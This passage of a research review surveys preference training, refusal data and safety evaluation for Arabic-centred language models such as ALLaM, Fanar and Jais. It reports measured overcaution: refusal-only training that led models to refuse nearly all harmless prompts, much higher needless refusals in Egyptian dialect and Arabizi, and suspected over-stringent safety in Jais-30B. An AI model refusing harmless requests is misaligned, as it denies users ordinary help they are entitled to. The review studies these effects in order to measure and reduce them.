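To see what refusals do on their own, the team trained each model on harmful prompts with only refusals as answers. The prompts came from BeaverTails, translated into MSA with the Hala team's models. After ten updates, or 320 examples, ALLaM and Llama refused practically everything, and Fanar refused 96 per cent of harmless prompts. The two Qwen models took about 30 updates to pass 80 per cent.

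Mixing in ordinary helpful answers prevented this collapse. When refusals made up 5 per cent of the mix, ALLaM refused more harmful prompts than before and slightly fewer harmless ones. Fanar also improved on both measures, but needed 20 per cent refusals in the mix to refuse 90 per cent of harmful prompts. The general-purpose models also passed 90 per cent, but they refused at least twice as many harmless prompts as before.

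These percentages are weak evidence for which settings would work elsewhere. The team picked the best settings using the same AraSafe prompts that it reports results on, which biases the results upward. Results also varied between runs for no clear reason. Four ALLaM runs on a mixture with 20 per cent refusals differed only in the order of the training file, which the software reshuffled anyway, yet they refused between 12.2 and 23.2 per cent of harmless prompts. Results for the chosen settings varied much less when the team repeated the runs.

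The percentages are also hard to apply to the builders' own data. Refusals made up only 0.5 per cent of the first Jais's SFT set, but that was about 44,500 examples. Zbib and colleagues don't report how many examples each of their mixtures contained, so readers can't tell whether the share or the number matters more.

### DPO and filters after SFT

For DPO, the team used 10,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one, and 10,000 harmless prompts. In one version of the data, both answers to a harmless prompt were helpful. In the other, the rejected answer was a refusal, which should have directly taught the models not to refuse needlessly. The change barely affected needless refusals, with a median shift of 0.4 points between the two versions.

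The effect of DPO depended far more on the model. The table shows the version of DPO that used refusals as the rejected answers. It made ALLaM refuse fewer harmful prompts but barely reduced its refusals of harmless ones. The Qwen models refused fewer prompts of both kinds. Llama became more cautious, refusing 31 per cent of harmless prompts even though half the pairs rewarded helpful answers. Fanar completed only the other version, which raised its refusals to 30.1 per cent of harmless prompts and 97.2 per cent of harmful ones.

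A builder's claim that DPO made a model safer is therefore weak unless it includes refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts, before and after DPO. Small changes in these rates are also uncertain, because the judge and the human annotators counted refusals differently. On a balanced part of the human audit, the judge counted refusals of 16.7 per cent of harmless prompts and 82.0 per cent of harmful ones, while the annotators counted 23.3 and 76.7 per cent. Several of the DPO effects are no larger than these differences.

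The team also tried Llama Guard 3, a moderation filter from Meta that doesn't officially support Arabic. It barely changed the results for the released ALLaM, which fits the English filter's weak Arabic scores in the FanarGuard tests. With Fanar, needless refusals fell from 28.8 to 5.4 per cent, which is strange because a filter that only blocks answers can't undo a refusal. The same problem appears after SFT, when adding the filter reduced the smaller Qwen model's refusals of harmful prompts from 92.8 to 82.4 per cent. The paper doesn't explain how the team combined the filter with the models, so these results are poor evidence about ordinary filters. The filter's verdict may have replaced the model's own refusal, or the judge may not have recognised the filter's message as a refusal.

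A different kind of filter uses the model's internal activations. Zbib and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations along which a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one 91 to 96 per cent of the time. With a threshold set for Fanar, this filter would refuse 16.5 per cent of harmless prompts and 82.4 per cent of harmful ones. Both figures are better than Fanar's starting rates. The threshold has to be set separately for each model.

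### Dialects and Arabizi

AraSafe is mostly in MSA, so the team made a further set of 730 prompts in several forms of Arabic. ALLaM refused 10.8 per cent of the harmless ones in MSA, 17.1 per cent in Levantine, 31.3 per cent in Egyptian and 45.0 per cent in Arabizi. Egyptians writing in their own dialect would therefore get about three times as many needless refusals as people writing in MSA. ALLaM still refused about 95 per cent of harmful prompts in Levantine and Egyptian, but only 70.0 per cent in Arabizi. Fanar refused 93.3 per cent of harmful prompts in MSA and 43.8 per cent in Arabizi.

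SFT on MSA refusals raised the Arabizi rates to 74.8 per cent for ALLaM and 53.3 for Fanar, so the training carried over only partly. The numbers are rough because GPT-4o-mini wrote the Arabizi versions, and annotators found 8 of 30 unnatural or changed in meaning. The judge was also right about only 77.5 per cent of Arabizi answers. Still, Fanar's drop of almost 50 points is probably too large for these faults to explain.

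### KTO and DITTO

Preference training is supposed to shape more than refusals. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) studied everyday customs, comparing SFT and DPO with two other methods, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization (DITTO). (This is a different team from the Liang and colleagues who worked on native alignment.)

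KTO doesn't need pairs. Each training example is a single answer with a label of good or bad, which is easier to collect from users than a ranking. Let $r$ be the answer's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. The losses are

$$\ell_{\text{good}} = 1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = 1-\sigma\big(-\beta(r-z_0)\big)$$

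where $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference in general. The team computed it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts, and never let it fall below zero.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, KTO's losses on the good and bad answers both start at 0.5. If the good answer's log-probability rises by 4 and the bad one's falls by 6, these losses drop to 0.40 and 0.35. If the log-probabilities instead fall by 2 and 12, DPO's loss is the same as in the first case, but KTO's loss on the good answer rises to 0.55. KTO therefore penalizes the fall in the good answer's probability, but doesn't fully prevent it, because the loss on the bad answer drops to 0.23 and the total still falls from 1.0 to 0.78.

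DITTO is meant for cases with very few examples. The builder first runs SFT on a handful of demonstrations, then has the model answer the same prompts. The builder pairs each demonstration, as the chosen answer, with the model's own attempt, as the rejected one. In later rounds, newer attempts also count as better than older ones. The model then trains on the pairs with the DPO loss. The team tried DITTO only on Qwen2.5 7B, with 10 to 100 examples, and both DITTO and SFT did better than DPO. DITTO's value for an Arabic-centred model is unknown.

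### Training on the customs of 22 countries

The team's dataset, ArabPref, has 15,530 training pairs in English and 15,530 in MSA. Each pair concerns a single country. For example, the preferred answers describe alcohol as forbidden in Saudi Arabia, acceptable in licensed places in Jordan, and ordinary in most restaurants in Lebanon. These country-level distinctions are much more specific than the "Arabic culture" in AceGPT's instructions to GPT-4.

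The customs come largely from English travel blogs, etiquette guides and government travel advice, and from an existing collection called CultureBank. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned this material into pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour. The pairs therefore lean towards advice for foreign visitors, which may differ from what Arabs expect of one another.

Forty annotators, nearly all living in their native countries, checked the test data. They rejected 15 per cent of the English test pairs, including 112 of the 144 for Somalia but none of the 329 for Egypt. The training pairs apparently did not go through this check, so those for Somalia may be mostly wrong.

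GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for cultural appropriateness in Arabic. CARE is an earlier preference dataset with human labels, and the Jais model is the 7-billion-parameter chat model adapted from Llama 2.

| Training | Jais | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 3.89 | 3.13 |
| CARE, DPO | 3.36 | 4.21 | 3.24 |
| ArabPref, DPO | 4.24 | 4.01 | 3.49 |
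| ArabPref, KTO | 3.62 | 4.33 | 3.50 |
| Both datasets, DPO | 4.28 | 4.27 | 3.76 |
| Both datasets, KTO | 3.86 | 4.32 | 3.37 |
| Both datasets, SFT | 4.42 | 3.94 | 3.36 |

Jais did best with plain SFT, Qwen with KTO and Llama with DPO. Each method used only one learning rate, so better tuning might change these rankings. Still, the Jais result suggests that good preferred answers can be as useful for SFT as in preference pairs.

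Other results in the paper cast doubt on the size of Jais's gain. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer that probably came from the same Gemini-based process as the training data, so a model could score well by copying the style of that data. On the team's multiple-choice questions about Arab customs, DPO on ArabPref raised Jais's Arabic score only from 39.4 to 40.2 per cent, or about eight more correct answers out of 992. DPO on CARE raised it to 45.6 per cent. In a side-by-side comparison of Arabic answers from two DPO versions of Jais, GPT-4o preferred the version trained on CARE alone 49.6 per cent of the time and the version trained on both datasets 42.6 per cent, although it had scored the version trained on both almost a point higher for cultural appropriateness.

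(The baseline is uncertain as well. In a discussion of model size, Liang and colleagues put the untrained Jais at 49.2 per cent in Arabic, ten points above the figure in their table of results.)

Human and GPT-4o scores for cultural appropriateness in Arabic had a correlation of 0.67, which is reasonable agreement, but the human raters came from only five countries. Jais scored lower on these questions than Qwen, a general-purpose model with no cultural training, which scored 57.6 per cent in Arabic.

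DPO on only the English half of ArabPref raised Jais's average Arabic score from 3.54 to 4.20, slightly more than training on the Arabic half did. This matters for builders with little Arabic data, because preferences can evidently carry over from one language to the other. But these English pairs were about Arab customs, so the result doesn't show that general English preference data, such as Falcon-Arabic's, would have the same effect.

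### Preference data from Islamic ethics

For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), Sencar, Beka and colleagues at QCRI and Hamad Bin Khalifa University asked senior scholars of Islamic ethics, theology and law to draw up principles for good answers before collecting any answers. An answer should, for example, separate historical practice from religious teaching, and distinguish a consensus among scholars from a majority or minority view. The team states that the data doesn't represent the range of opinion among Muslims. Most builders disclose less about whose judgment their pairs reflect.

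Seven experts worked on the data for about a year. They asked three models each question and kept the questions that at least one model answered unacceptably. They then wrote or edited a better answer, or approved one from a model. This produced 2,782 SFT examples and 5,386 preference pairs, in Arabic and English. Experts wrote the chosen answer in 91 per cent of the pairs. The team dropped a few examples that reviewers could not agree on, so the most disputed questions are probably missing.

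To test the data, the team trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a reduced form of the Fanar 2.0 pipeline. The baseline used none of the new data, the second version used the new SFT examples, and the third also used the new preference pairs. The three senior experts compared answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model produced them.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both fail |
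|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against new SFT data | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against new SFT and preference data | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| New SFT data against new SFT and preference data | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The new SFT examples clearly changed the model, although they were only about one in a thousand of its training examples. The effect of the preference pairs could be due to chance. This isn't surprising, since most of the chosen answers were probably already in the SFT set and the new pairs made up less than 3 per cent of the DPO data. The team did not test the preference pairs without the new SFT examples.

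Answer length complicates the main result. The baseline's answers averaged 152 words and those of the model with the new SFT data averaged 340, and longer answers tended to win. The experts wanted context and careful distinctions, which take space, but some of them may have preferred longer answers for their length alone. They also disagreed a good deal about individual prompts, with a kappa of only 0.18 when comparing the baseline with the new SFT data. But all three favoured the new data overall, which makes the direction of the result believable.

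These judges had led the teams that wrote the training answers, so they were well placed to decide whether a model followed their principles. Their verdicts are not evidence of what other Arabic speakers would prefer. The change barely showed in multiple-choice scores. After training on the new SFT data, the score on a test of Islamic knowledge moved from 74.2 to 74.0 per cent, and the score on ACVA fell from 80.3 to 79.1.

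### How to read AraTrust and AraGen

This insensitivity is a reason to be cautious about the safety scores of finished models. AraTrust tests truthfulness and safety in eight parts, all multiple choice. *Jais 2* reports scores of 88.4 per cent for Fanar-1-9B, 86.3 for the 8-billion-parameter Jais 2 and 83.9 for ALLaM-7B. The Hala team had measured ALLaM at 86.9. The two ALLaM scores differ by 3 points, more than the 2.4 points between ALLaM and Jais 2 in the first set, so the ranking means little.

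Some models also fail AraTrust for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 31.5 per cent on it and between 22 and 34 on the other five tests in the table, which include grammar and school exams. The answer format probably caused these low scores.

AraGen looks more relevant because models write full answers and the 3C3H grades include harmlessness, but most models get nearly the same score for harmlessness as for correctness. The two scores are identical for eight of the 17 models in the table and differ by less than a point for eight more. Fanar-1-9B scored 61.53 on both, and the larger Jais 2 scored 80.53 on both.

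ALLaM's second revision seems to be the exception, with 63.24 for correctness and 52.86 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is almost certainly a misprint, because the overall 3C3H score is the average of the six criteria, and ALLaM's reported total of 51.86 is correct only if harmlessness was 62.86.

The scores probably match because a wrong answer gets no credit on any criterion. That rule would explain why no model in the table scores higher on another criterion than on correctness. Under it, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, with none of those answers harmful, would get a harmlessness score of 60 whether the other 40 answers were grammar mistakes or dangerous advice. The model could then raise its harmlessness score by learning more grammar.

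### What none of these studies isolates

None of these studies isolates the effect of a preference stage on the safety of an Arabic-centred model. ALLaM had already undergone DPO before Zbib and colleagues trained it further, so their results show the effect of a second round. The ArabPref team started from a Jais model with no reported preference training, which is a cleaner test, but they evaluated it on customs rather than harmful answers. Sencar and colleagues gave all three of their models a DPO stage and varied only the data.

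The effect of the label source is equally hard to isolate. CARE has human labels and ArabPref's training pairs came from Gemini, but the two datasets also differ in size and subject. None of these studies had Arabic speakers and a language model label the same pairs and then trained a model on each set of labels. They also didn't compare translated refusals with refusals written by Arabic speakers, or include PPO or GRPO, so they leave the choices behind AceGPT and Yehia untested.

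Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Sencar and colleagues already have a base model, the SFT data and a set of expert judges. Training one more version without DPO, and testing every version on AraSafe's prompts, would show what the preference stage adds and whether it makes the model safer.

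## The pipelines compared, and what the reports leave out

No experiment isolates the effect of a preference stage on an Arabic model's safety, so comparisons of the pipelines rely mostly on the builders' own descriptions. The newest, *Jais 3* (2026), covers a family of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters from MBZUAI, Cerebras and Inception42. The team trained Jais 2 from scratch but built Jais 3 on K2 Horizon, an open model family that MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models had already trained to chat and use tools. It continued pretraining on 201.5 billion tokens, three quarters of them new and mostly Arabic material, and then ran SFT. The two further stages were final token preference optimization (FTPO), which trains the model not to get stuck repeating itself, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

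The table compares Jais 3 with twelve earlier models. "Not stated" means that the builder gives no figure or description in its paper, model card or launch post. The table omits Atlas-Chat and Hala because their builders added only SFT to other developers' chat models.

| Model | Year | Starting model | SFT examples | Preference method | Pairs | Source of labels | Safety stages | Alignment data released |
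|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-chat | 2023 | None (from scratch) | 9.7 million | None reported | None | None | Refusals in SFT; system prompt; classifiers and word lists in the service | Not stated |
| AceGPT | 2023 | Llama 2 | 363,155 | PPO | About 24,000 | GPT-4 (Arabic half), people (English half) | Filtered prompts; system prompt | Data and reward model |
| ALLaM | 2024 | Llama 2, or none | 6 million | DPO | About 245,000, from 25,854 triplets | People, who approved the chosen answers | Harmful topics among preference prompts; red-teaming | Not stated |
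| Juhaina | 2024 | Gemma 2 | About 600,000 | ORPO | About 40,000 | Arabic-speaking annotators | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fanar 1.0 | 2025 | Gemma 2 (Prime), none (Star) | 4.4 million | DPO | 250,000 | Public datasets, LLM judges, some users | Filtered SFT data; accounts of the service filter conflict | Not stated |
| Command R7B Arabic | 2025 | Command R7B, chat version | Not stated | DPO, in two stages | Not stated | Reward model and LLM judges; human share unclear | Mentioned without details | Not stated |
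| Yehia | 2025 | ALLaM-7B, chat version | None reported | GRPO | No pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmlessness as one of six grades | Not stated |
| Falcon-Arabic | 2025 | Falcon3-7B | 4.3 million | DPO | Not stated | Public datasets, one labelled by GPT-4o | Mentioned as an aim of DPO | Not stated |
| Nile-Chat | 2025 | Gemma 3, base version | 1.85 million | DPO | Not stated | A fixed rule: Claude's answer or the original one wins | Translated safety sets in SFT | SFT and preference data |
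| Jais 2 | 2025 | None | Over 20 million | DPO | Over 200,000 | Unnamed frontier model, public datasets | About 252,000 SFT examples; system prompt | Not stated |
| Fanar 2.0 | 2025 | Gemma 3, base version | 4.0 million | DPO | 280,000 | Public datasets, LLM judges, users' complaints | Sensitive topics among preference pairs; FanarGuard | Not stated |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic | 2026 | Hybrid Falcon-H1 design | Not stated | DPO | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
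| Jais 3 | 2026 | K2 Horizon, chat version | 22.2 million | FTPO, then RLVR | 19,769 prompts for RLVR | Programs, for RLVR | Safety examples in SFT | Samples, and checkpoints from every stage |

### Why most builders chose DPO

Eight of the 13 models were trained with DPO, and their builders give mostly practical reasons. ALLaM's builders cite a lack of time, and Abbas and colleagues cite computing demands for Fanar 2.0. Elm chose ORPO partly to save memory. Measured quality clearly influenced the choice only for Fanar 1.0. No builder has published scores for PPO and DPO on the same Arabic model and data, so the need to save time and computation explains the move away from PPO better than any measured advantage does.

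Computing hours were probably the smaller part of what PPO required. If each prompt with one of its two answers came to 500 tokens, ALLaM's 245,000 preference pairs would hold 245 million tokens, or 0.02 per cent of the 1.2 trillion on which the team continued pretraining its 13-billion-parameter model. PPO takes more computing than DPO because the model has to keep writing new answers. But even if it took ten times as much, it would have been a small part of a project that Bari and colleagues put at 5 million GPU hours. Engineers' time was more likely the scarce resource, since PPO requires building and debugging a system that runs four models together.

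Jais 3 is consistent with this explanation, because its builders returned to reinforcement learning for tasks that need no separate reward model. The 19,769 prompts cover instruction following, mathematics, code, grammatical analysis and diacritisation (adding the marks for short vowels). The largest model had about 10,900 more instruction-following prompts. Grammatical analysis and diacritisation are a clever choice because they test Arabic itself and their answers can be checked.

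The last two stages of Jais 3, however, do not deal with taste or custom. FTPO lowered the average rate of repetition loops from 13.8 to 1.2 per cent, and none of the RLVR tasks tests whether, for example, a reply about a funeral would offend the family. Whatever Jais 3 has learned about Arab preferences must come from its SFT examples, its pretraining text or K2 Horizon's earlier post-training, though Arabic was not a target language for K2 Horizon.

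### Human and AI judges

Human checking tends to limit the size of a preference set. SDAIA's reviewers approved 25,854 chosen answers and Elm's annotators labelled about 40,000 rows, while Jais 2 and both generations of Fanar have at least 200,000 pairs. AceGPT has even fewer Arabic pairs, 12,000, but only because its builders discarded GPT-4's inconsistent labels.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 because they considered human feedback too resource-intensive. At two minutes per pair, labelling 12,000 pairs by hand would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. That is a real burden for a university group with 24 GPUs, but a national laboratory has less of an excuse because the wages would be a small part of its budget.

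The developers' evidence that models can replace human annotators comes mainly from easy comparisons. In FanarGuard's harder test, the average LLM judge agreed with the annotators much less than the annotators agreed with one another.

A sensible pipeline would use models to reject plainly bad answers and people to decide the contested ones. QCRI came closest to this in Fanar 1.0, when it asked users to choose between answers to nuanced cultural questions. It did not publish the number of answer pairs, which could be anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

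### Answers written by other developers' models

Many builders also used stronger models to write the answers. GPT-4 wrote most of AceGPT's SFT answers, Claude wrote some of the chosen answers for Nile-Chat, and an unnamed frontier model seems to have written the chosen answers for Jais 2. Since then, QCRI and the Jais 3 team have relied more on open models. For one set of Jais 3 conversations, Qwen3.6-27B and gemma-4-31B-it played both the user and the assistant, starting from invented personas, and also judged the results.

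Other researchers can download open models and repeat the procedure, but using these models doesn't give Arab users a larger part in producing the data. When the same models write and judge a conversation, they may also miss their own mistakes, such as making a Moroccan persona sound like an American whose words have been translated.

The Jais 3 team found traces of such borrowing when it cleaned the mostly English chat data it reused from K2 Horizon. A search for other models' names flagged 789,812 of 13.7 million records. An LLM judge then confirmed 27,120 in which the assistant identified itself as another model, and 81 per cent of those named ChatGPT. The team deleted every flagged record, but a search for names can't find the tone, layout and opinions copied from other models.

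### Safety in the weights and in the service

Outsiders can test a model's safety training if they can download its weights. A hosted service is harder to assess, because its operator can change a filter or a system prompt without telling anyone. The first Jais and Fanar 2.0 combine safety training with safeguards outside the weights, while anyone who downloads Jais 2 can test all of its published safeguards.

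Safety data remains a small share of SFT in Jais 3, as in the earlier Jais models. The Jais 3 team drew its SFT mixture from a pool of 33.4 million examples, of which 259,813, or 0.8 per cent, belong to a category called "safety and identity". Some of these presumably teach the model its own name. Experiments by Zbib's team showed that the share of safety data is a poor guide to a model's behaviour.

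A small share doesn't rule out overcaution either. Huang and colleagues left Jais-30B's chat model out of one comparison because it did not answer multiple-choice questions, and they suspected "overly stringent safety measures". The model may instead have failed to follow the required format. G42 published no refusal rates that would help show which explanation is right.

Word lists are prone to false matches in Arabic because the language attaches short words such as "and" to the word that follows, and a filter has to allow for the extra letters. The Jais 3 team found that the list it used to clean training text was matching inside ordinary words such as *zabūn*, "customer". Correcting the list recovered 76.4 per cent of the dialect documents it had removed. The keyword lists in the first Jais's hosted service may have blocked many harmless messages in dialect for the same reason, though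 Sahu and colleagues didn't measure this.

Command R7B Arabic, Yehia and Jais 3 all started from finished chat models and so inherited some refusals. *Jais 3* cites research showing that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Builders who start this way should therefore retest refusals after fine-tuning, but neither Cohere nor Navid-AI has published such a test.

### Who the raters were

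Builders usually publish no more than a head count, from 12 people at Cohere and 28 at SDAIA to as many as 250 at QCRI and HUMAIN. Elm doesn't publish one.

None of these teams breaks down its raters by nationality or dialect, mentions their pay, or reports how often two people agreed when labelling preference data. Readers can't infer the raters' nationalities or dialects from a laboratory's location, because most residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreign nationals. A group of Arabic speakers in Doha could consist largely of Egyptians, Jordanians or Sudanese.

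Raters' pay and agreement affect quality as well as fairness. Raters who earn a fixed sum per item have a reason to hurry, and even a few bad pairs damaged early versions of ALLaM. Low agreement would show that the raters were careless or that the question divides Arabs. Developers should discard careless labels but keep real disagreements about, say, mixed-gender weddings, because they are useful information about users.

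The reports best describe the people who judged finished products. The FanarGuard paper gives the countries where its three annotators lived and how consistently they scored, and the AceGPT report gives separate counts for each evaluator. Neither group helped choose the preferred answers on which the models were trained.

### Guidelines and the identity of LLM judges

Instructions for models are easier to find than instructions for people. AceGPT's developers published the criteria they gave GPT-4, FanarGuard's developers published the scale for its judges, and the Jais 2 team published some of its rules for politically sensitive answers. Bari and colleagues give the instructions for people comparing finished models, but not for those approving or editing the preference data. This may be partly because a researcher can paste a prompt straight into an appendix, while human guidelines may be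 spread across training sessions, chat messages and a vendor's documents.

Without the raters' guidelines, it is hard to know why a rater chose an answer. Suppose the preferred reply to a question about inheritance gives only the traditional rule. The rater may have agreed with the rule or followed an instruction to defer to religious authority, and the preference pair would look the same either way.

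Most teams name the models they use as judges. The main exceptions are Jais 2, which used an unnamed frontier model, and Cohere, which used a panel of unnamed LLMs. For these two, readers can't check whether the same model both shaped the training and graded the results, as happened with AceGPT and Yehia.

### How much of the preference data is Arabic

Half of the preference pairs for AceGPT and Fanar 1.0 were in Arabic. SDAIA says ALLaM's preference triplets were in Arabic and English but doesn't give the split. The Jais 2 team and Cohere give no Arabic share, and TII names no Arabic preference set for Falcon-Arabic. Fanar's trouble with answers in the wrong language shows why other developers need to know the Arabic share.

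The reports give even less detail about dialect. Nile-Chat's pairs are mainly about Egyptian, and Elm prioritised MSA when collecting data, but no builder gives a figure for the share of dialect in its preference data. That data would be one of the first places to look for a cause of ALLaM's needless refusals in Egyptian.

The Jais 3 team shows that such counts are possible, at least for SFT. Its pool contains 5.9 million dialect examples, including Arabizi and dialect-identification exercises. They make up 18 per cent of the examples but only 2 per cent of the tokens. Most must be short, so they probably teach the model more about recognising and translating dialect than about holding a long conversation in it.

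### Ablations and error rates

Among the reports in the table before Jais 3, only the AceGPT paper gives scores for the same models with and without the preference stage. QCRI tested alternatives to DPO, Elm ran pilot studies, the Nile-Chat team experimented with DPO settings, and Cohere tested individual datasets, but they did not publish the results. A table of scores from each team would save other developers from repeating these experiments.

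*Jais 3* reports results for its last two stages, and the team has also released checkpoints from continued pretraining, SFT, FTPO and RLVR for all six models. Anyone with enough GPUs can give each version the same harmful requests or questions about customs and see which stage changed the behaviour. SDAIA could allow the same comparison for ALLaM by releasing the SFT-only version it must have trained before running DPO.

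The Jais 3 team is also unusually open about mistakes in its data. It estimated that 18.6 per cent of the answers in one set of synthetic English questions were wrong, and that at least 9 per cent remained wrong after repairs. When it reused part of Jais 2's SFT data with newly generated answers, an LLM judge rejected 21 per cent. Humans rated only 50 short samples of its translated reasoning data. Data that other teams generated or translated by similar methods probably has comparable faults.

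### What is public

Cohere and the AceGPT team both used reward models, but only the AceGPT team announced that it was releasing its own. It also announced the release of its data, as the Nile-Chat team did for its SFT and preference sets. Most other developers drew on public datasets but did not publish their final selection.

The 2025 review by Alkhowaiter and colleagues gives an idea of which datasets are available to everyone else. They used scripts to collect descriptions of Arabic datasets from the Hugging Face Hub, removed test sets by hand and sorted the rest into 12 categories. They also tried GitHub and Kaggle but found very few datasets there with usable descriptions. They graded each dataset on documentation, popularity, adoption, maintenance, licensing and scientific backing.

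Translation, question answering and summarisation dominated the 366 datasets they could sort. Only 12, or 3 per cent, concerned robustness and safety (eight), cultural alignment (three) or ethics, bias and fairness (one). Another six contained dialogue, the kind of text a chat model most needs to imitate. They found no datasets for system prompts or function calling.

None of the review's 12 categories is for preference pairs. Any public preference set would be under another heading or among the 341 datasets that the team could not categorise, so the review doesn't show how many exist. The count of eight safety datasets is also uncertain. Alkhowaiter and colleagues say in their methods that they collected details of gated datasets (those that require permission to download) by hand, but in their limitations they say that the review omits private and gated resources. Owners have good reason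 to restrict access to examples of harmful text, so the true number may be higher.

The safety datasets that the team graded for documentation and licensing all scored high on both, and most had been updated within six months. Yet few models seem to use them, with an average of 1.4 models on the Hub listing each one. The average for the three cultural datasets was 1.7. Actual use may be somewhat higher, because builders often don't list every dataset on a model card. Either way, a small team can't easily learn which safety data has worked for others.

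The grades also don't measure the quality of the data itself, because Alkhowaiter and colleagues worked from dataset descriptions. They did not measure how the data affects a model. A dataset with a clear licence and a thorough description could still consist of mistranslated refusals. They recommend native Arabic data over translations, which is reasonable given the cultural evidence, but they did not test whether it works better.

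### Refusals on religion and politics

Developers rarely publish a full list of the subjects their models should avoid or treat with care. For the first Jais and for ALLaM, they name only broad subjects, not the answers they wanted the models to give. Jais 2 and FanarGuard are easier to criticise because their developers disclosed more.

The omission matters more because governments back several of these models, including SDAIA's and TII's. Abbas and colleagues report that Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology sponsored the first Fanar to support "sovereign AI technology development". The reports contain no evidence that officials dictated particular answers. But without a published policy, users can't tell whether a model avoids criticizing governments in general or criticizes its sponsor less than other governments.

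Researchers could test this on any model with public weights, without the builders' help. They could write 50 questions about corruption, elections and prisons, ask each one about all 22 Arab countries, and compare the refusal rates. A model with an even-handed policy should refuse at roughly the same rate for every country. This would take only 1,100 prompts per model, plus Arabic speakers to check the answers.

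### Gaps with a good excuse and gaps without one

To replicate a pipeline, another team needs the training settings and either the data or a precise way to regenerate it. Among the older models, AceGPT and Nile-Chat come closest to providing these. SDAIA's DPO settings for ALLaM are fairly complete, but they are of little use without the preference pairs. The DPO settings for Falcon-Arabic and Jais 2 are too ambiguous to copy reliably. Jais 3 comes with code, configurations, training logs and checkpoints, but only samples of the data. Others can therefore continue training from any stage, but they can't rebuild exactly the same model.

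Judging whose preferences a model reflects requires much less information. A page listing the raters' countries, dialects, instructions and rate of agreement, and naming any LLM judges, would answer most of the question even without the preference pairs. Releasing the pairs doesn't necessarily answer it. Human evaluators' complaints led to Nile-Chat's preference pairs, but outsiders could read every pair without learning who those evaluators were.

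Some gaps have respectable explanations:

- **User privacy.** ALLaM's testers and Fanar's users wrote some of the prompts, and may have included personal details.
- **Licences.** SDAIA used proprietary Arabic sources, and 5.9 per cent of the text for Jais 3's continued pretraining consisted of books supplied by partners. The teams may have no right to republish either.
- **Terms of service.** Some AI companies restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. This could explain why the Jais 2 team doesn't name its frontier model, though that is a guess.
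- **Commercial interest.** Cohere sells access to its models, and good preference data is expensive to copy.
- **Misuse.** A collection of harmful answers, such as the rejected ones in Fanar 2.0's pairs, could help someone train a harmful model.

Bari and colleagues say that ALLaM's pretraining text was being audited and that they did not know when, or whether, they could share it. Most builders do not explain why they withhold material.

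None of these reasons applies to summary figures. A developer could publish the number of raters from each country, their rate of agreement, the share of pairs in dialect, and the refusal rates before and after training without revealing any user's words or infringing a licence. These figures also have little commercial value. OpenAI had users' prompts to protect too, but it published how many raters worked on InstructGPT and how often they agreed.
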